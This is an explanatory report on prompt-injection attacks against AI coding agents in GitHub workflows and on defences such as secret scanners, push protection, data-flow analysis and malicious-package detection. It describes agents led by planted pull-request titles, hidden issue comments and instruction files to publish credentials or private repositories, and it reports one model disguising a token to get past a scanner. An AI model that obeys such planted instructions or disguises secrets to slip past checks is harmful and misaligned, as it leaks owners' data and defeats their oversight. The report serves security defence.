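Security researcher Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that outsiders could make three coding agents publish secrets. In his account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), he explains the attack's name as a play on "command and control". The attacker sends instructions and collects the results through GitHub, so they don't need a server.

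| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the secrets appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | A comment and the build log | Rated it critical, blocked one tool, added security advice to the documentation; paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | A public comment | Added cautionary text to the agent's standing instructions; paid $1,337 |
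| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | A commit in a pull request | Called it a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions; paid $500 |

The attacks required an agent that read outsiders' text and could run commands on a machine that held secrets. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts. An outsider's pull request could therefore expose secrets only if the project had chosen a setting that made them available. The Copilot attack also required someone at the project to assign the issue to the agent, although that person would have seen only the harmless part of the issue.

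The Copilot case is the closest to the running example because the credentials left in a commit. Guan got past all three of GitHub's protections. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the commands the agent ran, but other programs on the same machine still held the credentials. It scanned the commit for secrets before the push, but the scanner didn't recognize the credentials in the form in which the agent wrote them. It also restricted network connections, but the firewall allowed connections to GitHub.

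The vendors' fixes were narrow. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google's agent kept the same tools after the change, and that Anthropic had blocked one tool instead of allowing only the tools a security review needs. He expected the attack on Claude to work again with different wording, but he didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix. Anthropic told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which puts the responsibility on projects that let outsiders trigger it. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue with no significant risk, then reopened it after he showed that Copilot's own code was meant to prevent the exposure.

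None of the three vendors published an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Projects on older versions may therefore not have known they were exposed. Microsoft separately reported that Claude Code's general GitHub Action could expose CI secrets when it processed untrusted content.

Guan advises treating an agent like a new employee and giving it only the tools and secrets its role requires. That would have stopped the Claude attack however the pull request title was worded, because an agent that only reviews code has little need to run commands.

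### GitLost (July 2026)

Noma Labs, the research group of Noma Security, got an agent to publish private files without taking any credentials. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets a project describe an automated job in plain language for an agent to carry out. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), when someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and body and posted a comment in reply. The workflow could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma filed an ordinary-looking issue in a public repository, and the agent copied the contents of a private repository into a public comment.

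To exploit the GitLost flaw, an outsider only needed to be able to open an issue. Sasi Levi of Noma, quoted in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, described the agent as a "credentialed actor" that can read repositories the attacker can't. Agentic Workflows keeps access tokens outside the agent's container, but this doesn't help when the workflow itself has permission to read the private files and post the reply.

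Publications disagreed about who was to blame for GitLost. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treated it as a product defect, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) called the workflow misconfigured. In July, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had yet to document it. Projects therefore have to apply a simple remedy themselves, which is to keep any agent that answers public issues from reading private repositories.

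The same combination had already caused a failure in another GitHub product, the connector between AI models and GitHub. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner discovered this in 2025, according to Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*. GhostCommit, also from July 2026, was another demonstration of prompt injection against coding agents.

### Success rates in live workflows

A disclosure shows that an attack worked, but usually not how often it fails. In *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues ran eleven attacks five times each in temporary repositories they owned. They tested GitHub workflows built on Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and the coding agent Cline. In every case, an outsider's contribution started the agent without anyone's approval. They used the published configurations, except that they changed Gemini's trigger so that pull requests from forks could reach secrets.

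At least one serious attack worked against each vendor's agent, but success depended heavily on where the instructions were placed. Of the nine models in the main comparison, six ignored every instruction in the text of a pull request or issue, while seven followed the instructions in both configuration-file attacks.

Coding agents look in the repository for an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and treat it as guidance from the project's owners. When a CI server prepares to review a pull request, it copies the contributor's version of the files, including any instruction file the contributor has added, so the agent follows instructions from the person whose work it is reviewing.

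A paired test with Gemini isolates this effect. A request for the agent's API key failed in all five runs on each of three models when placed in the pull request's description, but the same request succeeded in all five when placed in the instruction file. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't help if the software around it presents an outsider's file as the owner's.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, complied with both. All three companies have since released newer models. The vendors also learned of the attacks before publication, so some may no longer work. Five runs are also too few to estimate success rates precisely, since five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and five failures with one as high as 43%.

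In one attack, an outsider exposed data without stealing a credential by posting an issue that led Cline, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, to list the owner's private repositories in its public reply. Isbarov and colleagues also tried two of the Claude attacks on the code hosts GitLab and Hugging Face, where the configuration-file versions succeeded every time. An attempt to steal a token through the pull request's description worked in all five runs on Hugging Face, but had failed on GitLab and the original host.

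Of 14 attack variants that succeeded in real workflows, AgentDojo, a widely used simulator, classed ten as failures, and two other simulators missed all 14, largely because they don't reproduce the files and credentials on a CI server. Another attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account but always failed from an outsider's, because GitHub's rules kept the workflow from starting. A demonstration in a researcher's own repository can therefore overstate what an outsider could do.

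Isbarov and colleagues tested the defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. Four stole credentials, four made the reviewer overlook a security flaw, and one ran up the owner's bill. They also gave the agent five legitimate review tasks to see how much each defense interfered with normal work.

| Defense | Legitimate reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Credential thefts among them (of 4) |
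|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Don't save the repository token on the CI server | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Those three plus the author restriction | 3 | 0 | 0 |

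GitHub's standard step for copying a repository saves the token in a file by default, where the agent may be able to read it. Turning this off takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so a project has little reason not to do it. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, but one review failed because it needed the command line. Preventing the agent from merging code didn't stop any of the thefts, because the secret had already leaked in the review comment.

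Running the agent only for trusted authors blocked every attack because outsiders couldn't use it. That may be unacceptable to an open-source project that wants their contributions reviewed. The restriction also wouldn't stop a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged. Removing Markdown files covers only the format that Isbarov and colleagues tested, and agents can load instructions from other kinds of file. Taking all agent configuration from the main branch would apply the same defense more generally.

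### What people actually hide on GitHub

In their November 2026 census, Nakibly and Babo looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June through September 2026, about 95 million items. They added roughly 48 million older items, comments and reviews from GH Archive, a public but incomplete record of GitHub activity.

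About 4.9 million of these items contained hidden text, most of it harmless, such as notes to human editors. Two language models narrowed them to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 60% of those, GitHub had copied the text from the project's form for new issues or pull requests, and a check against the forms removed them. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

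Two-thirds of the 2,281 were projects' messages to their own agents, for instance to claim a task so that another agent wouldn't start it. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, such as the language of its reviews, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. The remaining 43 (2%) were attacks, which is about one in every 3.3 million items.

The stronger of the two models had labeled 1,019 of the manually reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 were. Another 11 real attacks had a different label. Relying on the model's labels would have made the count more than 20 times too high.

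Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use an agent for some other purpose, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. Eleven of the 16 were copies of one issue that a single account filed in its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on it to follow the account and star its projects, so fewer than 43 people were involved. Some of the other attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran.

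The attacks were concentrated on well-known targets. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four between March and August. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's tools or output fields, so they must have studied the project's workflow first.

### Replaying the attacks on newer models

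The census didn't show whether any agent had obeyed. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models, each with a short description of the targeted agent's job and imitation tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra followed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight (19%), one only in part. Those eight included four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

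Companies tend to choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue, so the vulnerable model is also likely to face these attacks. The replay may understate the danger because each model gave only one response, so an attack that needed several steps couldn't finish. It may also overstate the danger, since a real project could have defenses that the imitation lacked. Opus 5.5 resisted the attacks but gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so an attacker could still have kept it from doing its job.

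When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any of the attacks. This was almost certain to happen because every attack in the sample was in a hidden comment, and the test doesn't show how models respond to visible instructions. Removing hidden comments is still useful, and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent already does this, according to documentation that the study cites. The filter would block the hidden instructions in Guan's Copilot attack, but not the visible titles he used against Claude and Gemini. Removing every hidden comment also deletes the messages that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only the hidden comments that outsiders write.

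### Demonstrations and real frequency

Neither the demonstrations nor the census shows how often outsiders obtain secrets. The demonstrations measure success under conditions that researchers chose, and the census counts one kind of attempt without recording the outcomes. Together they suggest that a vulnerable setup is easy to exploit and that few people have tried.

The census certainly misses some attempts because it excludes visible instructions, private repositories, and the configuration files that worked best in GitInject. Even if there were ten times as many attacks as it found, they would appear in only about one in 330,000 items.

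However, an average over all of GitHub is a poor guide to the risk for a particular project. Many of those items were probably never read by an agent with access to secrets, while a prominent project that advertises its automated triage can expect repeated attempts. Attackers also don't always need prompt injection, and the campaign of November 2026 relied on stolen accounts instead. If companies protect their accounts better, attackers may find prompt injection more attractive.

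Real attackers have also been less careful than the researchers about how the data leaves. At least six of the 43 attacks relied on an outside server to receive it. A strict network block would have stopped those transfers, so companies should keep one even though it wouldn't have stopped Guan's attacks or GitLost.

Old attacks also remain a risk. On November 10, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. If a company gives a new agent access to its past issues, perhaps to look for duplicates of the settings-page bug, the agent can read whatever outsiders wrote there before it was installed.

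## What can secret scanners find in a commit?

Secret scanners work best on credentials with a recognizable form. Large providers give their access tokens a fixed format, so a scanner can find them reliably. The database password in the running example is much harder to find because a password can be any string.

### Known formats and nearby words

A scanner compares the lines that a commit adds with a list of patterns, usually one for each kind of key. A pattern might require a certain prefix followed by a set number of letters and digits. GitHub redesigned its tokens in 2021 partly to make them easier to identify. One kind of token had been 40 characters long and used 16 symbols, which gave it 160 bits of randomness (GitHub, 2021). The new version has only 30 random characters, but they come from 62 symbols, so it has about 178 bits and still leaves room for identifying marks.

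A strict format also helps a scanner reject lookalikes. In August 2026, GitGuardian's general-purpose detectors stopped reporting supposed GitHub and npm tokens that fail a format check. According to GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.169.1* (2026), this significantly reduced false alarms in the company's internal tests. But formats change, as when GitHub (2026) announced in April that one type of token would grow to about 520 characters and vary in length. The prefix stayed the same, but rules that expected the old length needed an update.

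Some keys have no distinctive format, so scanners also look at the words around them. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for keys to the fitness service Strava. The key is just 40 letters and digits, so the rule also requires the word "strava" within 40 characters of it. Checking nearby words can still produce false matches. The scanner TruffleHog mistook part of a GitLab documentation address for a GitLab token because the fragment was the right length and "gitlab" was nearby.

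### Entropy, hashes and test data

Many scanners also test how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is a character's share of the string, and the sum covers each distinct character once. The result is in bits per character.

- In "aaaaaaaaaaaaaaaa", the only character has a share of 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the string scores 0.
- In "0123456789abcdef", each of the 16 characters has a share of 1/16. Each contributes (1/16) × 4 = 0.25, so the string scores 4.

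Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters and ignores their order, so a high score doesn't mean that the string is hard to guess. Basak and colleagues compare a long, key-like string with "ThisIsAReallyLongString", a phrase nobody would call random. The two score about 4.12 and 4.09, which is too close for any practical threshold to separate them. (The paper gives slightly different values and scores the phrase higher.)

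Hashes cause a similar problem. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the commit's contents. The hash is normally 40 characters long and uses the same 16 symbols as the second string above, so its score is usually close to 4, the maximum for 16 symbols. A real key written in those symbols scores about the same, so a threshold low enough to catch the key will also flag the hashes. Short passwords are easy to miss. An eight-character string can't score above 3, because log₂ 8 = 3, so even a random eight-character database password would usually score lower than a harmless hash.

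Test data causes false alarms because developers often make it look realistic. A program that handles payment keys needs a dummy key of the right shape for its tests, and the dummy matches the pattern for a real one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, used TruffleHog to scan 2022 copies of public repositories, then had security specialists review 2,000 of its alerts. Fewer than 3.4% were real leaks, and a developer who has to read about 30 alerts to find one real secret may soon stop reading them. The rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4% of all alerts in the scan, and many of those were commit hashes or default settings.

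### Checking whether a secret still works

A scanner can remove much of this noise by testing whether a credential works. If a repository's owner turns on GitHub's validity checks, GitHub sends each secret it recognizes to the issuing provider, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for Stripe, Telegram, SendGrid, and more* (2024). In March 2026, GitHub (2026) added npm access tokens to the types it can check.

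A confirmed secret needs urgent attention, but an unconfirmed one may be just as dangerous. Passwords, private keys and internal tokens often have no outside service that can verify them. For example, GitHub has no provider to ask about the password for a company's internal database. GitGuardian found that teams that prioritize only verifiable secrets miss 46% of the critical ones. This figure comes from open incidents at its business customers, and "critical" means at least 85 out of 100 on GitGuardian's own risk score. GitGuardian sells this kind of scoring, and a different score could give a different percentage.

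A secret can also keep working after a scanner finds it. Of the credentials leaked on public GitHub that were valid in 2022, over 64% still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian says this is mainly because a credential that several systems use is hard to replace. If a company finds its database password in a commit but doesn't know which systems depend on it, the company may put off replacing the password to avoid breaking them.

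### Push protection

GitHub's push protection scans for secrets during the upload, before they become public, and rejects the push if it finds one. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* shows the error message, which includes the type of secret and instructions to remove it or request a bypass.

GitHub offers push protection for user accounts and for repositories. The account version is on by default. The repository version requires the Secret Protection product and is off until an administrator enables it, according to GitHub's *What is push protection?*. The repository version suits a coding agent better because it doesn't depend on the settings of the account that pushes. It also creates an alert when someone bypasses the block. A company should let only people bypass the block, since an agent that could supply its own justification could get past the check.

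Push protection looks for fewer types of secret than an ordinary scan because a false alarm interrupts someone's work. GitHub's product managers told InfoQ (2023) that it blocks only types with low false positive rates. New providers can also take time to be added, and their keys can leak in the meantime. GitGuardian gives the example of 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek, which it found in 2025.

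Push protection did not cover ordinary passwords when GitHub introduced AI-based password detection in 2024. GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024) explains that the AI detection searched files in Git but not issues or pull requests, and put its alerts in a separate tab. GitHub labeled the tab "Experimental" when the feature became generally available that October, according to *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024). In the running example, the feature might have recognized the database password, but only after the push had made it public.

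### Scans of agents' own changes

In October 2025, GitHub began automatically scanning the changes made by its own coding agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the checks cover secrets, vulnerable code and newly added dependencies. If they find a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. GitHub later extended these checks to Claude, Codex and other third-party agents that work in GitHub repositories (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

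The scans are free and on by default, but repository administrators can turn them off, as GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) explains. GitHub reports that the scans have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities". That figure counts leaks and vulnerabilities together and doesn't show how many secrets the scans missed.

Copilot's agent pushes commits while it works, so fixing a problem before the pull request is finished may be too late. The company still has to replace any secret pushed in an early commit.

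When a developer runs Claude Code or Codex in a terminal, the scanning depends on how the developer and the company have set up their tools. One option is to connect the agent to GitHub's scanner through MCP. GitHub (2026) introduced this as a preview in March, and it was generally available by May, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Expands Secret Scanning with General Availability of MCP Server Integration* (2026). The agent sends its code to GitHub and gets back the location of any secrets, but only when its instructions or the developer call for a check. This helps a careful agent avoid leaking secrets by accident, but it can't be the only safeguard, because an agent that has followed an outsider's instructions might never run the scan.

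### Precision and recall

Researchers judge scanners by two percentages. Precision is the share of alerts that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that the scanner finds. In 2023, Basak and colleagues tested nine tools on 818 public repositories that contained 4,457 different secrets:

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
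| An unnamed commercial tool | 25% | 48% |
| GitGuardian's ggshield | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% |
| SpectralOps | 1% | 67% |
| Whispers | 1% | 38% |

These versions are now old, but the trade-off between finding more secrets and raising fewer alerts remains. GitHub's scanner raised 1,721 alerts and missed most of the secrets, while SpectralOps found two-thirds and raised 1.5 million alerts. The recall figures are probably too high for all nine tools, because the benchmark includes only secrets that matched at least one of 761 search patterns.

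Newer comparisons give more reason to distrust a single ranking. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested Gitleaks, TruffleHog and a scanner Mishra developed on keys placed in different but ordinary positions in code. Sometimes a scanner recognized a key in one position and missed it in another. When the surrounding text changed, one tool missed six of the nine types of key it normally detects. Mishra's first fix for a different tool solved the original problem but made two detection rules fail in a case they had previously handled.

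The design of the test also changed the results. TruffleHog found 67% of the keys when each was alone in a file and all of them when several appeared together. Mishra's scanner raised the most false alarms on invented examples but the fewest alerts per line on 292,527 lines of real code. The comparison covered only ten types of key, and each tool found either every sample of a type or none. Mishra therefore found no statistically significant difference in recall and declined to rank the tools.

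Scanning the source code may also miss secrets that the build adds later. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) studied about 2,000 web applications and other web assets at one organization and found that 113 of them sent working credentials to visitors' browsers. Gorijala then tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from the published code. The best static scanner, which examines files without running them, found 36.6%. Gorijala's own scanner, the best of those that also account for how the application behaves when it runs, found 77.8%. All nine missed 27 of the credentials (13.9%), and every static scanner missed those that the application stored in encrypted form.

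The results come from a single organization that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The practical lesson for a company with a coding agent is to scan the finished package as well as the commit.

### Language models as scanners

Language models can help separate real secrets from lookalikes because they can use the meaning of the surrounding code. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the benchmark that Basak and colleagues had used. Tested on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, it missed 37 secrets and raised four false alarms. GPT-4o, given a few examples but no special training, reached 93% precision and 95% recall.

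Half of the test strings were real secrets, which made high precision easier to achieve. Fewer than 3.4% of the TruffleHog alerts that Wang and colleagues reviewed were real. If each model kept its error rates on those alerts, GPT-4o's precision would fall to about 33%, while the specially trained model's would be about 93%. The trained model may have had an unfair advantage from seeing some of the test secrets during training, because the benchmark contains many copies of the same secrets and Rahman and colleagues don't describe removing duplicates before dividing the data.

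Wang and colleagues built Argus, a system in which several language-model agents check a suspected secret's format, the text around it, and how the rest of the project uses it. It achieved 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall on 97 samples, at a total cost of $2.21. Both systems start with strings that search patterns have already picked out, so they can reduce false alarms but can't recover a secret that the patterns missed.

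Asking a general model to read whole files has worked less well. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that agents built on open-source models flagged harmless constants, including Python's name for Monday, as hard-coded secrets. The agents typically took 30 to 90 seconds per file. The test included older, smaller models such as Qwen2.5, so its results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

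### VibeGuard's checks before publication

A commit scan wouldn't have prevented the Claude Code source map leak, because the build created the file that exposed the code. Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, responded with a tool that checks a project between building and publishing. It looks for five kinds of problem:

- source maps that contain the original code
- packaging rules that fail to exclude private files
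- credentials written into the code
- risky dependency settings
- stray files such as private keys and debug logs

VibeGuard stops the publication if the findings exceed a limit the company has set. Some findings, such as a source map containing the original code, stop it regardless of the limit.

Xie tested VibeGuard on eight invented projects, seven with planted problems and one without. VibeGuard found all 17 problems and raised two false alarms, for 100% recall and 89.47% precision. It blocked the seven faulty projects, including a copy of the Claude Code leak, and passed the clean one.

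This shows that the checks work on the problems Xie designed them to catch. Only two of the 17 findings were in the credentials category, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence of how well VibeGuard finds secrets. Xie calls the recall an upper bound until someone tests the tool on real projects, and expects it to miss credentials in disguised or unusual formats. VibeGuard covers only JavaScript and Python packages.

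### Secrets without a recognizable form

A secret scanner recognizes secrets by their form, so it can miss altered secrets, private text and images. Scanners can cover some alterations, but not every possible one. GitHub has detected its own tokens in Base64 encoding since February 2025 (GitHub, 2025). *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (GitHub, 2025) reports that it added some other companies' keys later that year. But in Guan's 2026 demonstration, Copilot's agent published credentials in a form that GitHub's scanner didn't recognize.

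Language models can also reproduce part of a secret or describe it in a sentence. *PRISM* (2026) notes that scanners such as TruffleHog aren't designed to catch partly reconstructed secrets in a model's free-form output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identifies a similar gap for credentials embedded in an agent's plain-language instructions.

A search for credentials misses much private data, such as a customer's complaint or a plan to buy another company. This text has no key format, and its entropy is the same as that of any other English text. Some tools can read text in images, including the unnamed commercial scanner in the 2023 comparison, which could find secrets in images and scanned documents, but a search for credentials still ignores customer details.

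### Searching for the secrets the agent could read

Unlike a general scanner, a company has the exact values of the secrets it gave the agent, so it can search for them in every commit, message, filename and pull request before anything leaves the sandbox. In the running example, a search for the database password would find it in the test file even if the password were short and had no special format. A long random token would almost never match by chance, so a match would be good grounds for blocking the push.

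GitHub's nearest equivalent is a custom pattern, which an organization writes to find its own internal secrets. GitHub announced in *Secret scanning now push protects custom patterns* (2022) that these patterns could block a push. Administrators can also record whether a secret found this way is still active, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026). A pattern works well for a family of internal tokens with the same prefix. To find a single password, the organization would have to put the password itself in the pattern, which creates another copy to protect.

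A separate program outside the sandbox could do the search instead, but it would need access to all the secrets, which would make it an attractive target. Storing only fingerprints of the secrets reduces that risk for long random tokens, but less so for short passwords, because an attacker who obtained the fingerprints could try common passwords until one matched.

The search finds only credentials on the list, so it would miss one that the agent found in an old log or in the repository's history unless the company had already listed it. It also raises false alarms when a listed password is a common word. If the database password is "postgres", which is also the name of a popular database program, the search will flag harmless documentation until the company changes the password.

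Exact matching also fails if the agent changes the secret. The company can search for common re-encodings too, but like any other scanner, the search can't cover every possible alteration. The company can search for customer names from a test database in the same way, although common names will raise false alarms. A summary of a confidential plan in the agent's own words would pass, because the company can't search for every way of describing the plan.

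## Can program analysis find code that would leak data later?

A commit can contain no private data and still cause a leak, for example if a changed test prints a CI server's settings. Program analysis can find some of this code, because the instructions that read and send the data are in the commit. But leaks are rare, so a tool that checks every commit will usually raise far more false alarms than true ones.

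### Tracing a value from source to sink

Data-flow analysis traces where a program's values can go, without running the program. In a harmless example, a weather program reads a city name from an environment variable, adds it to a web address and requests the forecast from that address. The analyzer looks for a path from the environment variable, called the source, to the network request, called the sink.

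GitHub's analysis tool, CodeQL, represents the program as a graph. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, the nodes are the parts that carry values when the program runs, and the edges show how data can move between them. In the weather program, the path runs from the environment variable to the city name, then to the finished address and then to the request.

Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would lose track of the city name once the program added it to the address. Taint tracking also follows anything derived from the original value, such as y when a program computes y = x + 1. The company can also tell the tool which steps make the data safe. Semgrep, another analysis tool, reports a path only if the program hasn't checked or cleaned the data along the way.

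CodeQL can analyze one function at a time, which is fast and fairly precise, or follow data through the whole program, which takes much more computing. Checking an agent's commit usually requires whole-program analysis, because the function that reads a password and the function that sends it may be in different files. The company also has to list the right sinks, the operations through which data could leak. If it lists only network requests, the analysis will miss a test that prints the server's settings to a log.

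The analyzer would also find legitimate paths from source to sink. The web application in the running example, for instance, has to send its password to the database to log in. The company therefore has to approve the database as a destination and keep the list of approved destinations up to date.

Data-flow analysis can't recognize private data that has been written into a file as a constant. If the agent has copied a password into a test, the analyzer treats it like any other text, because the program never reads it from a source. A search for the password itself would find it.

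GitHub also warns that CodeQL can't trace data through library functions whose source code is unavailable, and that some behavior isn't determined until the program runs. The data flow graph has no nodes for "if" statements because they don't carry values. A program that behaves differently depending on a secret can therefore reveal something about it without creating a path in the graph, even though this is a leak under noninterference.

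### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better engineering can narrow these gaps, but no tool can close them all. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can correctly answer a nontrivial question about program behavior for every program. A question is nontrivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, such as "Will this program ever send the password?"

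A perfect leak checker cannot exist. Suppose someone had one. Take any program P that sends nothing itself, and imagine a second program that runs P and then sends the password. The second program leaks the password only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but usually far too many to check one by one.

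Rice's theorem still allows a tool to be right about most of the programs people write. It also allows a tool that never approves a leaking program, as long as the tool may reject harmless ones. A useful tool of this kind rejects only programs it can't show to be safe. For example, a company could reject any test that reads environment variables unless the analyzer can show where every value goes.

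A strict rule like this is less of a burden with an agent than with human developers, who may resent rewriting harmless code to pass a check. An agent can often rewrite the code in minutes. However, it might also change the code just enough to avoid being flagged, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised a token to get past a scanner. The company should keep the rejected versions and have a person review repeated failures.

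### Scanners for malicious packages

Researchers have mostly tested this kind of analysis on malicious packages, because they have thousands of known examples and no comparable collection of agent-written commits that leak data.

GuardDog is a free scanner from Datadog, the monitoring company. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) describes the scanner's two types of rule. One identifies what a package can do, such as make network connections, and the other looks for signs of a threat, such as the names of sensitive files. GuardDog looks for places in the code where a package can do something harmful and also seems to be doing it.

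The scanner then gives the package a risk score out of 10. The worst single risk and the code's specificity to malware each count for 30% of the score, and the attack's completeness and sophistication each count for 20%. A score of 7 or more means the package is probably malicious. The previous version listed every match, each only a weak signal, without an overall assessment.

This scoring suits malware better than careless code. A test that prints all its settings when it fails is neither sophisticated nor a complete attack, so it would probably score low.

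The best evidence on false alarms comes from a live test on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, trained a machine-learning model on features such as calls to sensitive functions and scripts that run during installation. They then tested it on about 92,000 new releases over 37 days, of which 216 were malicious. The model can be strict or lenient, depending on the false-alarm rate the user will accept:

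| Maximum false-alarm rate | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |

The reported share of malicious releases caught is probably too high at every setting, because the 216 releases counted as malicious are only those that public databases listed or that the researchers confirmed after an alarm. Any malicious release that nobody noticed was counted as harmless.

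The best setting depends on who has to review the alarms. PyPI's maintainers had about 20 minutes a week to do so, and they had already ended an earlier scanning project because it raised too many false alarms. A company has fewer packages to watch. Montaruli and colleagues also monitored 584 packages used by a large software company. At the 10% setting, the model raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or just over one a day. None of those packages was attacked during the test, so the test couldn't measure how well the model detects attacks.

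Results on a standard collection of packages can be misleading. At the 1% setting, the model caught about 95% of the malicious packages in one such collection but about 69% in an earlier live test. An older version of GuardDog caught under 7% in the same collection, although Datadog has since replaced its rules and scoring. When Montaruli and colleagues disguised the malicious code without changing what it did, their model's detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training the model on disguised examples raised the rate to 87%.

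Scanning packages one at a time can also miss an attack. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers split malicious code between packages from different accounts, so neither package looked malicious by itself. A company should therefore scan all of a project's dependencies together, as the project will use them.

### Language models as reviewers

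A language model can consider whether a change makes sense for its stated purpose, a check that is hard to write as a fixed rule. Datadog uses one to review its own pull requests, nearly 10,000 a week. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that the first version wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Six months of work on the instructions and test data brought that rate below 0.03%, or about three false alarms a week.

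The system's balanced accuracy was over 93.5%. This is the average of the percentage of malicious changes it caught and the percentage of harmless changes it cleared. If it cleared nearly all the harmless changes, it could have missed up to 13% of the malicious ones. It caught every malicious commit from known npm attacks in Datadog's collection, but Datadog also uses past attacks to improve the system, so new attacks may be harder to catch.

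Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe a later version with two stages. A cheap model screens every change, and a more capable one investigates suspicious ones, for instance by checking the author's history or commits that were later reverted. On 690 test changes, the second stage reduced false alarms from 17 to zero. The reported accuracy of 99.86% implies one remaining error, which must have been a missed attack.

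Zero false alarms in 690 changes would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, even if all the changes had been harmless. In tests on whole packages, the system caught 95.5% of the confirmed malicious ones. Doutre and colleagues describe its false-alarm rate on these packages as low but give no figure. Datadog sells this kind of detection, and both sets of results come from its own tests.

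Independent results vary much more. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones, using several types of instruction. The models missed few malicious files, but in 51% of the setups, fewer than half the files they flagged were malicious. GPT-4.1 did best, making no errors in eight of its ten setups.

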